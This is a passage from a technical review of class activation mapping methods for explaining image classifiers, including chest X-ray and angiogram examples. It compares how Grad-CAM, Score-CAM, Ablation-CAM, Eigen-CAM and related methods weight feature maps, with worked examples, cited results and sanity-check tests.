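The bigger maps fitted the objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by map and object divided by the area covered by either. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% on the ResNet and HiResCAM 29.1%. On the DenseNet the difference was only half a percentage point. So a map can gain overlap with an object by spreading beyond the evidence. (They also report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the network used is always zero. This follows from the proof, because HiResCAM itself supplied the reference, so it isn't a separate finding.)

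Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a more independent test in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows couldn't affect the score. Then they made 200 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the bottom strip. Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip. The strength of its map there, measured as the root of the sum of squares, averaged about 22% of the strength of the whole map, compared with 49% for an evenly bright map. For HiResCAM, the figure was exactly zero. For Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, it was roughly 20%, so the cause is probably the use of a single weight per feature map rather than the gradient itself.

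Grad-CAM can mark the wrong part of a medical image and miss the right part. Draelos and Carin show this for two lung findings on chest CT, using a network trained on a collection of 36,316 scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, which made it look as if the network had used the wrong organ. These examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

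### Small features and small weights

Chattopadhay and colleagues argued instead that Grad-CAM misses parts of the class region because a feature that occupies few cells gets a small weight, however important it is.

Suppose a patient's image shows two lesions, which cover 12 and 3 cells of a 7 × 7 grid and activate different feature maps. Each map and its gradients equal 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradients over all 49 cells gives the maps weights of 12/49 and 3/49. The smaller lesion is then a quarter as bright as the larger one, even though every lesion cell has the same activation and gradient, and it disappears if the display hides everything below half the maximum.

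The argument depends on each lesion activating a different feature map and on the gradient being zero where the feature is absent. If the same map responded to both lesions, they would share a weight and be equally bright. The gradient can also be nonzero where the feature is absent, in which case the weight no longer follows the size of the lesion.

Grad-CAM++ was meant to even out these weights. It drops the negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

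$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\max\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\,0\right)$$

With α = 1/12 in the large lesion and 1/3 in the small one, both feature maps would get the weight 1. But Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the method hardly does this in practice. The usual implementations compute

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

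When Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs, the second term in the denominator was usually so small that α stayed close to 1/2. A constant α leaves the two lesions at a ratio of 4 to 1. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the formula's derivation, which treats α as a constant although it depends on the activations.

Grad-CAM++ differs from Grad-CAM in practice mostly because it drops negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas showed that Grad-CAM with this one change performs almost the same as Grad-CAM++. In the four-cell example, dropping negative gradients raises the weight of map B from −0.25 to 0.5, and the result is (4, 1, 1, 1). This restores the missing lesion cells, but it also gives a positive value to cell 4, which was the strongest evidence against the class.

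### Scores that have levelled off

Like a plain gradient map, Grad-CAM can miss evidence whose effect on the score has levelled off. Let activation a come from one lesion and activation b from another, and let the score be

$$S_c = \min(a, 1) + b$$

A network with ReLUs can compute this. If a = 3 and b = 1, each lesion contributes 1 to the score of 2. But a is far above the point where its contribution levels off, so the gradient with respect to a is zero and Grad-CAM shows only the second lesion. HiResCAM also misses the first lesion, because it multiplies the activation by the gradient, and 3 × 0 = 0. Removing a would lower the score from 2 to 1, which is one reason some methods mask or remove feature maps instead of using gradients.

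Another remedy is to average the gradient over a range of inputs. As *a* rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 until *a* reaches 1 and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change in *a*, which is 3, gives the correct contribution of 1. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) and *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) both build on this idea.

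The second of these works attributes the problem to the network's output, whose gradient nearly disappears when the network is close to 100% certain. With a sigmoid output, that alone shouldn't hide part of a lesion, because it shrinks all channel weights by the same factor. Grad-CAM normally uses the raw score anyway, although Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use the probability. Grad-CAM can miss part of the lesion when a feature levels off inside the network while others don't.

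### Networks that end in average pooling

For many medical classifiers, none of the causes described so far applies at the last layer. In CheXNet, as in standard DenseNets and ResNets, the gradient at that layer is the same in every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM hardly differs from CAM. Multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, therefore makes no difference either. Draelos and Carin conclude that all three methods give the same map for such networks after the same ReLU and scaling.

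Gradients like (0, 1, 1, −3) can't occur at CheXNet's last convolutional layer. Because everything above the feature maps is linear, the size of a lesion doesn't affect the weight, and the raw score can't level off. Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at this layer won't improve coverage, since both methods produce the same map. The two methods are no longer equivalent at earlier layers or in networks with several dense layers.

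But maps from pooled networks are often partial too. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) attributes this partly to training, with an argument that is nearly the reverse of the one behind Grad-CAM++. Pooling averages each feature over the whole grid, so a feature that fills few cells has a small average. Training has to give such a feature a large weight for it to have much effect on the class score.

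In their example, one channel responds to a bird's head and another to its body. Both have similar peak activations, but after pooling the head channel has the value 2.5 and the body channel 9.9. The trained weights are 0.04 and 0.01, so the two channels contribute almost equally to the score. CAM applies these weights to the maps before pooling, so the head's peak is about four times as bright as the body's. The map is still consistent with the score because the body's contribution is spread over more cells, but a viewer who looks only at the bright part will miss the body.

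So a small lesion may look faint in one network's heatmap and brighter than everything else in another's. In CheXNet's heatmaps, a small, distinctive opacity seems more likely to stand out, while a large, hazy one next to it stays faint. This inference comes from photographs of birds, though, and may not hold for X-rays.

### The grid, the ReLU and the cut-off

The coarse grid also limits coverage. If an X-ray shows 35 cm of the patient, each of CheXNet's 7 × 7 cells spans 5 cm. A lesion that extends only a little way into neighbouring cells may activate them too weakly to show on the map. Coverage is less of a problem for a small nodule, because the highlighted patch is much larger than the nodule and covers it.

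Enlarging the heatmap can also cut off the edges of the class region. Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which makes the values fall off evenly from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. If a single bright cell has only dark neighbours, just 61% of its area stays above half the maximum. An earlier layer has a finer grid, but they found that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much worse there.

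In the blind-strip experiment, HiResCAM left 61% of the image dark, although the network was blind to only 24% of it. The other dark pixels could still affect the score through cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells in the last layer the evidence reached, but not all the pixels it came from.

The final ReLU can blank out cells that lie inside the object. Bae and colleagues describe a channel that responds to the bodies of both cats and dogs and has a negative weight for "dog". In a photograph of a dog, this channel lowers the map's values on the dog's body. In two collections of photographs, channels with negative weights overlapped the object about as much as channels with positive weights.

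One solution is to set the negative weights to zero, which *Beyond Softmax* (2025) reports generally improved localisation for both CAM and Grad-CAM. In a pooled network, this is the same as dropping negative gradients, which is roughly what Grad-CAM++ does. But it discards the evidence against the class, the same step that makes guided backpropagation nearly insensitive to the class. If pneumonia and effusion share a feature that counts for one and against the other, the clamped pneumonia map could highlight the effusion as well. Better coverage may therefore come with weaker class discrimination.

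Finally, much depends on where the display cuts the map off. Chattopadhay and colleagues measured the IoU between the maps and boxes drawn around objects in PASCAL VOC 2012, with different cut-offs:

| Cut-off, as a share of the maximum | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The two methods perform almost equally when the cut-off is zero. Much of what Grad-CAM misses at a 50% cut-off is therefore probably in the map, but faint.

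A cut-off tied to the map's maximum is also sensitive to a single hot spot. Bae and colleagues compared an image whose strongest activations were concentrated in one small region with an image where they were more spread out. The same cut-off rule kept 23% of the first image and 40% of the second. When they tied the cut-off to the 90th percentile of the map's values instead, it kept about 35% of each. Selvaraju and colleagues used a low cut-off of 15% in their localisation test, but then drew a box only around the largest connected patch. If pneumonia in two lobes produced two separate patches, that rule would drop the smaller one, however bright it was.

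### When the classifier needs only part of the lesion

A map that leaves out part of the lesion is faithful if the classifier didn't use that part, even though such maps have counted as failures so far. Bae and colleagues point out that a monkey's head is enough to recognise a monkey. Likewise, if a network can detect pneumonia from one lobe, evidence from another may add little.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) calls the focus on the most distinctive parts a limitation, but for a task that aims to cover the whole object. An explanation aims to show what the network used. Draelos and Carin argue against judging an explanation method by its IoU with an object, because a faithful map of a network that uses the background will have a low IoU. They also say that only a proof can establish faithfulness. That seems too strict for a single image, where one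 can at least check whether the unmarked part affects the class score.

Some evidence suggests that Grad-CAM leaves out parts of the image that the network uses. Chattopadhay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heat map, which darkens everything the map doesn't mark, and ran the network again. On ImageNet, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 47% with Grad-CAM's maps and 37% with those of Grad-CAM++. If Grad-CAM's maps had marked all the evidence, darkening the rest should have had less effect. However, a larger map always preserves more of the image, and the darkening itself may disrupt the network's prediction.

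Suppose a patient has pneumonia in one lobe of each lung, but the map marks only one of these lobes. In a pooled network, one can first check the CAM values from before the ReLU and the cut-off. Clearly positive values in the unmarked lobe mean that the display hid them, while values near zero mean that those cells contributed little to the score.

In any network, one can cover the lobes and compute the class score again. With made-up scores, the possible results look like this:

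| | Nothing covered | Unmarked lobe covered | Marked lobe covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map missed evidence | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The network used only the marked lobe | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Either lobe was enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the network used only the lobe that Grad-CAM marked, a method that also marked the other lobe would match a radiologist's outline better but describe the network less accurately. If either lobe was enough for the classification, the Grad-CAM map is incomplete, but covering only the unmarked lobe wouldn't show this because the network could still use the marked one, so the test also has to include covering the marked lobe alone and covering both.

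A grey patch used to cover part of the lung can itself look like pneumonia. If the score stays high, the network may be responding to the patch, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a different filling, such as a blurred copy of the covered region.

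## How gradient-free methods weight the feature maps

A gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, so Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM make a large change instead and run the network again. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map, Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero, and both calculate the map's weight from the new class score. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score and takes its weights from the first principal component of the feature maps. All three methods add up the weighted feature maps, as Grad-CAM does.

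### Score-CAM keeps one feature map at a time

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a stencil for the image. For an X-ray X, the steps are:

1. Run X through the network once and store the feature maps of the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
2. Enlarge feature map k to the size of the X-ray and rescale its values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The result is the mask $H^k$.
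3. Multiply the X-ray by the mask, pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was where the feature was strongest and fades to zero elsewhere.
4. Run the masked X-ray through the whole network and subtract the class score of a baseline image $X_b$, which is zero everywhere.
5. After doing this for every feature map, turn the results into weights with a softmax across the channels.

$$s_k = S_c(X\circ H^k) - S_c(X_b), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

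Score-CAM's softmax makes all the weights positive. It also ignores any constant subtracted from every score, so the baseline's score cancels out. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, the final ReLU on the weighted sum does nothing, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out. The lowest weight a channel can get is close to zero, so Score-CAM can't represent evidence against a class.

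With the softmax, a channel whose masked image scores 3 points higher gets about 20 times the weight, and Wang and colleagues found that this helps separate classes. On a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the cat map marked both animals when they used the raw scores as weights, but only the cat when they applied the softmax. In another photograph, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, and Score-CAM still marked the right animal for each.

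The softmax has to work on raw class scores, as it does in their algorithm. If it used probabilities instead, which can differ by at most 1, no channel could get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and the map would be close to a plain average of the feature maps, whatever the class.

To compare Score-CAM with Grad-CAM, Wang and colleagues multiplied 2,000 ImageNet photographs by their heat maps, with half of the pixels blanked out, and ran VGG-16 again. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM somewhat, because Score-CAM also sets its weights by scoring masked images. In *Reliable or Deceptive?*, Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on VGG-19 and found no such advantage, with average drops of 12.75% for Score-CAM and 12.51% for Grad-CAM.

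A more basic problem is that the weight depends on what the mask leaves visible in the image, not on how the network uses the channel. Suppose one channel responds to ribs and has no influence on the pneumonia score. Its mask may still leave the pneumonia visible, because the ribs overlap the lungs in the X-ray. The masked X-ray then gets a high pneumonia score, so the rib pattern gets a large weight in the pneumonia map.

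This may be why Score-CAM sometimes highlights things that have little to do with the class, a weakness that Sahar and colleagues also mention. In *Recipro-CAM*, Byun and Lee (2022) show a photograph of a spoonbill that ResNet-50 classified as a pelican, where Score-CAM highlighted the surface of the lake most strongly. In a photograph of warplanes that the network classified as an aircraft carrier, Score-CAM highlighted part of the Statue of Liberty. Byun and Lee chose these examples while presenting a rival method, though they also show photographs on which Score-CAM did best.

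### Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and set one feature map at a time to zero. If $S_c^{(-k)}$ is the class score without map k, the channel weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(-k)}}{S_c}$$

If removing a map lowers the score from 4 to 3, its weight is 0.25, and if the score rises to 5, the weight is −0.25. Unlike Score-CAM, the method measures how the score changes when a map is removed, and it can give a map a negative weight.

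Dividing by $S_c$ scales all the weights equally, so it makes no visible difference as long as the score is positive. But in a classifier with sigmoid outputs, the raw score is negative whenever the probability is below 50%. Suppose the pneumonia score is −1 and removing a channel that supports pneumonia lowers it to −2. The weight is then (−1 + 2)/(−1) = −1, so the channel is wrongly counted as evidence against pneumonia. Leaving out the division avoids this error for findings with a predicted probability below 50%.

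Desai and Ramaswamy compared maps of equal size by keeping the same number of pixels for each method. When they kept the top 30% of pixels on VGG-16, the class probability fell by an average of 38.85% with Ablation-CAM, 43.36% with Grad-CAM and 60.01% with Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ had beaten Grad-CAM in a test by its own authors, which Desai and Ramaswamy attribute to its larger maps.

### When the score has levelled off

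The repair that both methods offer is easiest to see with a score that one feature can fully satisfy. Let a and b be the activations of two feature maps, each responding to a different lesion, and let the class score be

$$S_c = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

The score rises with a + b until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If a = 2 and b = 0, the gradient is zero for both features, so Grad-CAM's map is empty. Yet removing the first lesion lowers the score from 1 to 0.

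If a = b = 1, the gradient is again zero. Removing either feature now leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough, so Ablation-CAM's map is empty, like Grad-CAM's. Score-CAM keeps one feature at a time, and each gives the full score of 1 on its own, so it gives weight to both.

Score-CAM has the opposite blind spot. Suppose the network recognises a disease only when both signs are present, with the score ReLU(a + b − 1):

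| | One lesion present (a = 2, b = 0) | Either is enough (a = b = 1) | Both are needed (a = b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for a and b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Drop when a or b is removed | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score with only a or only b | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

In the last column, each feature scores nothing on its own. After the softmax, Score-CAM would give both the same weight as a channel that has nothing to do with the disease. (The table assumes that masking the image switches off one feature and leaves the other unchanged, which real masks do only roughly.)

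Shapley values, from game theory, handle all three cases. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one by one. In both cases with a = b = 1, each feature gets 1/2. With 2,048 channels there are too many orders to try, so methods such as LIFT-CAM approximate these values, as Eshghi and colleagues describe.

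The evidence for this repair in real networks is mostly pictures. Desai and Ramaswamy show photographs chosen because VGG-16's class output had levelled off, so the examples don't show how often this levelling off occurs. Some of the photographs contain two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. In these, Grad-CAM's map for one object also marked the other, while Ablation-CAM's map marked only the correct one.

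### What changes in a network with average pooling

In networks like CheXNet, the score can't level off above the last feature maps. With $\bar A^k$ for the mean activation of map k, the class score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\bar A^k$$

Setting map k to zero removes one term of the sum and lowers the score by $w^c_k \bar A^k$. Ablation-CAM's weight is therefore

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k\,\bar A^k}{S_c}$$

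which is the CAM weight times the map's mean activation, divided by the score. The method then multiplies by the activations once more when it adds up the maps, so the strength of a channel counts twice. Unlike CAM's values, Ablation-CAM's generally don't add up to the class score.

Ablation-CAM multiplies each channel's CAM weight by its mean activation, which can help or hurt coverage. In Bae and colleagues' bird example, CAM makes the head about four times as bright as the body, while Ablation-CAM makes them about equally bright (0.04 × 2.5 = 0.100 for the head and 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.099 for the body). But if two lesions covering 12 cells and 3 cells activate different channels equally strongly, and those channels have the same CAM weight, CAM shows the lesions equally bright, while Ablation-CAM makes the small one a quarter as bright as the large one.

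Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM seem to differ little overall. Desai and Ramaswamy expected them to perform almost the same on ResNet-50, because it has no dense layers before the output. Keeping only the top 20% of pixels lowered the probability by an average of 31.01% with Ablation-CAM and 31.70% with Grad-CAM. For a classifier like this, there is little reason to prefer Ablation-CAM at the last layer, since plain CAM already divides the score exactly among the cells.

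### Eigen-CAM leaves out the class

Eigen-CAM, which Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, introduced, arranges the activations in a matrix O with one row for each grid cell and one column for each channel. For ResNet-50's last layer, that makes 49 rows and 2,048 columns. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition factorises the matrix, and the heat map is its projection onto the first column of V:

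$$O = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad L = O\,v_1$$

The entries of $v_1$, one per channel, are the channel weights. Of all weight vectors of the same length, $v_1$ gives the map with the largest sum of squares. It therefore favours channels that are strongly active and channels that are active in the same places as each other. If the feature maps have passed through a ReLU, all the weights can be chosen to be zero or positive.

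Eigen-CAM's formula contains no class score, so the method is class-agnostic and gives the same map for every finding. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect the contribution to the class prediction. A gradient-free method is therefore not necessarily class-discriminative. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM depend on the class only because they measure the class score.

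Muhammad and Yeasin regard this independence as a strength. They argue that methods that send a quantity back from the output give distorted maps whenever the classifier is wrong. In one of their examples, VGG-16 classified a photograph as a dogsled with 54% probability, against 13% for a collie, and Eigen-CAM marked the collie. They also altered photographs almost invisibly until VGG-16's prediction changed. Grad-CAM's maps changed too, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical.

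That stability is useful for finding objects. It could also help a developer work out where an error arises, because an unchanged Eigen-CAM map suggests that the convolutional layers still respond to the same structures. But a map of the collie doesn't explain why the network predicted "dogsled". Guided backpropagation gave a similarly unchanged map when Nie and colleagues changed a network's prediction from "panda" to "busby".

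Eigen-CAM also did well at drawing boxes around objects in the ImageNet validation set. On VGG-16, 47.67% of its boxes were wrong, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM. But most of these photographs show one main object, so a class-agnostic map loses little. The Grad-CAM results also look suspicious, because Muhammad and Yeasin list an error rate of 55.37% for CAM and 75.29% for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, although the two methods give nearly the same map on such a network. They ran Grad-CAM themselves and copied the CAM figure from earlier work, so a different cut-off or layer may explain the gap. Eigen-CAM's error rate on this network was only 0.3 percentage points lower than CAM's.

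### One weight per channel is still too few

None of these weighting rules solves the problem of the four-cell lesion. In that problem, map A is active in cell 1 and map B is active in cells 2 to 4, but map B counts against the class in cell 4, which is healthy. If a linear layer with zero bias follows, the class score is 2.

Without map A the score is −2, and without map B it is 4, so Ablation-CAM's weights are (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and (2 − 4)/2 = −1. For Score-CAM, map A alone scores 4 and map B alone scores −2, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.998 and 0.002. Eigen-CAM gives map A a weight of 1 and map B a weight of 0, because the maps don't overlap and map A has the larger sum of squared activations (4² = 16, compared with 3 × 2² = 12 for map B).

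| Before the final ReLU | Cell 1 (lesion) | Cell 2 (lesion) | Cell 3 (lesion) | Cell 4 (healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution to the score | 4 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score-CAM | 3.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Eigen-CAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three leave cells 2 and 3 dark or almost dark. No other choice of weights would do better, because map B has the same value in cells 2, 3 and 4, and a single weight can't brighten two of them and darken the third. (Eigen-CAM's result is also fragile. If map B's activations rose from 2 to 2.4, their squares would add up to 17.28, and the method would mark cells 2 to 4 and leave out cell 1.)

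ReciproCAM, Byun and Lee's method, avoids the problem by masking positions instead of channels. It keeps all the channels in one cell of the grid, sets every other cell to zero, and runs the rest of the network. The resulting class probability becomes that cell's value. In the example, the raw scores of the four cells on their own are 4, 2, 2 and −6, which equal their true contributions and the HiResCAM values.

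ReciproCAM then rescales the map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the values range from −6 to 4, a cell that contributed nothing ends up at 0.6, so strong counter-evidence in one place can make neutral tissue look important. Masking one position at a time also misses evidence that depends on two positions together, for the same reason that Score-CAM misses features that matter only in combination.

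### Computing cost

ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps, so Score-CAM needs 2,048 forward passes in addition to the first one. Byun and Lee timed several methods on this network with a fast graphics card and averaged over 1,000 photographs:

| Method | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| ReciproCAM | 13.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.0 |
| Score-CAM | 2,039.7 |

A radiologist who opens one X-ray could wait two seconds for a Score-CAM heat map. At these speeds, however, a research group mapping all 112,120 X-rays in CheXNet's collection would need about 64 hours with Score-CAM and half an hour with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM saves some time because its masks don't depend on the class, so a single set of passes yields the scores, and therefore the maps, for all 14 findings.

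Ablation-CAM needs just as many runs, but each run can start at the stored feature maps and go through only the layers above them. This may be why *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* calls the method fast, while Byun and Lee count it among the slow ones. If those layers are just average pooling and one linear layer, the weights can be calculated directly from their formula, without extra runs. ReciproCAM needs 49 partial runs for a 7 × 7 grid, while Eigen-CAM needs only one forward pass and the decomposition.

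Other variants reduce the number of runs by grouping channels or masking only some of them. Ablation-CAM++ removes groups of similar feature maps together, and *Cluster-CAM* (2023) sorts the maps into clusters before masking. gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose the most important channels and applies Score-CAM's masks only to those, so it is not gradient-free. According to Eshghi and colleagues, masking fewer channels makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

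Another reason to avoid gradients, unrelated to map quality, is that software for running trained networks, such as ONNX or OpenVINO, often supports only the forward pass. Byun and Lee designed ReciproCAM for this situation, which could also arise in a hospital that runs a supplier's classifier. The software must still give access to the feature maps.

### Masked images are unlike the training images

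A common objection to Score-CAM is that its masked images are unlike any the network was trained on. CheXNet, for example, was trained on complete chest X-rays. A Score-CAM mask would leave one soft-edged patch of the chest visible and fade out the rest, and the network's output for that image may reveal little about how it classifies the original X-ray. The score could fall because the mask hid the lesion, or because it hid the outline of the lungs, which the network may need to classify the lesion.

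The faded area can also affect the score. Wang and colleagues set the baseline to zero, which in their normalised images is an average colour rather than black. On an X-ray, the faded parts would turn grey, which can look like pneumonia. A mask that hides more of the lung adds more grey, so masks may raise the pneumonia score by different amounts, and the softmax cancels only an increase that all masks share. Channels that respond to small areas outside the lungs could therefore get too much weight.

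It isn't clear how much this distorts Score-CAM's maps in practice. Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to the design of the mask as a recurring weakness of gradient-free methods. Mitra and colleagues' results with ScoreCAM++ give some idea of the effect. Their method needs as many forward passes as Score-CAM but replaces the rescaling to between 0 and 1 with tanh, which pushes large activations towards 1 and leaves small ones near 0. On ImageNet photographs, this lowered the average drop from 8.48% to 4.17% for ResNet-18 and from 12.75% to 7.28% for VGG-19.

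So a seemingly technical choice can matter more than the choice between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, though, because ScoreCAM++ also applies tanh to the feature maps in the final sum. Tanh gives all activations above 2 nearly the same value, which probably enlarges the bright area, and a larger bright area preserves more of the image in this test.

The objection applies less strongly to Ablation-CAM. The image stays intact, but the layers above receive a combination of activations that perhaps no real image would produce. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* mentions a milder change, replacing the feature map with its average instead of zero. ReciproCAM makes a drastic change by setting 48 of 49 cells to zero. Neither change does any harm if only average pooling and a linear layer follow, because changing some terms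 of the sum doesn't affect the others. The objection is serious when several nonlinear layers follow, and most serious for Score-CAM, which sends every masked image through the whole network.

### Signature Activation and the whole artery

In *Signature Activation*, Tello Ayala, Fahed and colleagues (2023) deliberately ignore the class to cover more of the image. They work with coronary angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries taken after a dye injection. A cardiologist looks along the whole vessel for narrowings, but Grad-CAM marks only patches around the lesion. They worry that if a patient has a moderate lesion in one place and a mild one in another, a map that highlights only the moderate lesion could lead the doctor to overlook the mild one.

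Their method treats each feature map as a foreground on a background. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the map as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with its own strength. The method keeps only the sign of each strength, plus or minus, so that all the waves become equally strong. A smooth background consists of a few strong waves and loses most of its influence. A small, bright structure consists of many weak waves and comes through. The method then transforms the signs back into a grid, squares the values, averages them over all K channels, and smooths the result with a filter B that preserves edges:

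$$M = B * \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Big(\text{IDCT}\big(\text{sign}(\text{DCT}(A^k))\big)\Big)^2$$

IDCT is the inverse discrete cosine transform. The formula contains no class score and no channel weights. Because it keeps only signs, a channel that barely responds to the image counts about as much as one that responds strongly.

The mathematical support for this procedure is an earlier theorem that it roughly recovers the location of the foreground in an ordinary image if the foreground is small enough and the background consists of few enough waves. Tello Ayala and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the same holds for feature maps deep inside a network.

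For the medical evaluation, Tello Ayala and colleagues trained one classifier to detect lesions in the right coronary artery and another for the left. A cardiologist inspected 790 angiograms with their maps. The researchers report that the maps highlighted all the relevant parts of the artery and that the brightest areas tended to coincide with the lesion. They give no scores, no count of failures and no ratings of other methods' maps.

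The ImageNet test did measure coverage, using boxes around objects and the ConvNeXtLarge network. Signature Activation's boxes were wrong in 64.1% of cases, Eigen-CAM's in 67.3% and Grad-CAM's in 92.4%. The cut-off for each image was adjusted until the number of boxes matched the true number, so these figures aren't comparable with Muhammad and Yeasin's. Both class-agnostic methods did much better than Grad-CAM, as expected in a test that rewards marking whole objects.

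Tello Ayala and colleagues call their maps more faithful than Grad-CAM's because the classifiers, like cardiologists, use the whole vessel. They don't test that claim, for instance by covering the healthy part of the artery and recomputing the score. The dye makes the vessel the most prominent structure in the image, and a method built to extract the foreground could highlight it even if the classifier relied only on the narrowing. In their example with two lesions, the classifier has learned to detect only moderate and severe ones, so a map that also marks the mild lesion could be useful to the doctor but wouldn't explain the classifier's decision.

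## Tests that alter the model or the image

A developer can test a heat map without a clinician by changing something the map ought to depend on. The developer can replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect anything the network learned. With the trained network, the developer can also remove or restore pixels in the map's order of importance and see how the class score changes.

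### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made randomisation a standard check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of trained networks in a cascade, one layer at a time from the output layer down, until no trained weights were left. After each step they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

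The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network was random. This agrees with the theory of Nie and colleagues. A simple edge detector also produced pictures strikingly similar to these maps, as it did in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

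Another version of the test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it reproduced them for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily take them for a sensible explanation. If a method produced the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses as for one trained with the real diagnoses, the maps couldn't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

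Grad-CAM's pass is open to some doubt. On Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did when compared by structural similarity, one of the measures used. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two maps together, failed the test, but its maps should have changed if Grad-CAM's patch had moved to another part of the photograph. Grad-CAM's patches may therefore have changed shape while staying roughly where they were.

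Adebayo and colleagues didn't test gradient-free CAM methods, but some results can be predicted from the formulas. Eigen-CAM uses only the feature maps, so randomising the layers above them doesn't change its map, and it must fail the first step of the cascade on a network like CheXNet. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM take their weights from the class score, so randomising those layers changes the weights but not the feature maps. If most of the feature maps are bright in the same place, any positive mixture of them will still be bright there. Score-CAM seems more likely to have this problem because all its weights are positive.

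### Tasks with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the tasks used. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so an untrained network responds to the digit, and a correct map of the trained network should also mark it. The two maps can therefore match even if the method is sound.

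In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. To isolate the effect of the network, Yona and Greenfeld take an image x and average over several tasks t on which one could train a network:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(H(x;f_t)-H(x;f_0)\big)\,\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here H is the heat map, $f_t$ the network trained on task t, and $f_0$ an untrained network. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks. They added three artificial ones, designed so that a trained network needs different parts of the image from those an untrained network responds to:

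- Half of the MNIST digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to recognise which digits were incomplete. On complete digits, its guided map clearly differed from that of an untrained network.
- Some digits got an added rectangle or empty circle. One network learned to recognise the addition and another the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In the published examples, guided backpropagation marked the added shape for one network and the digit for the other.
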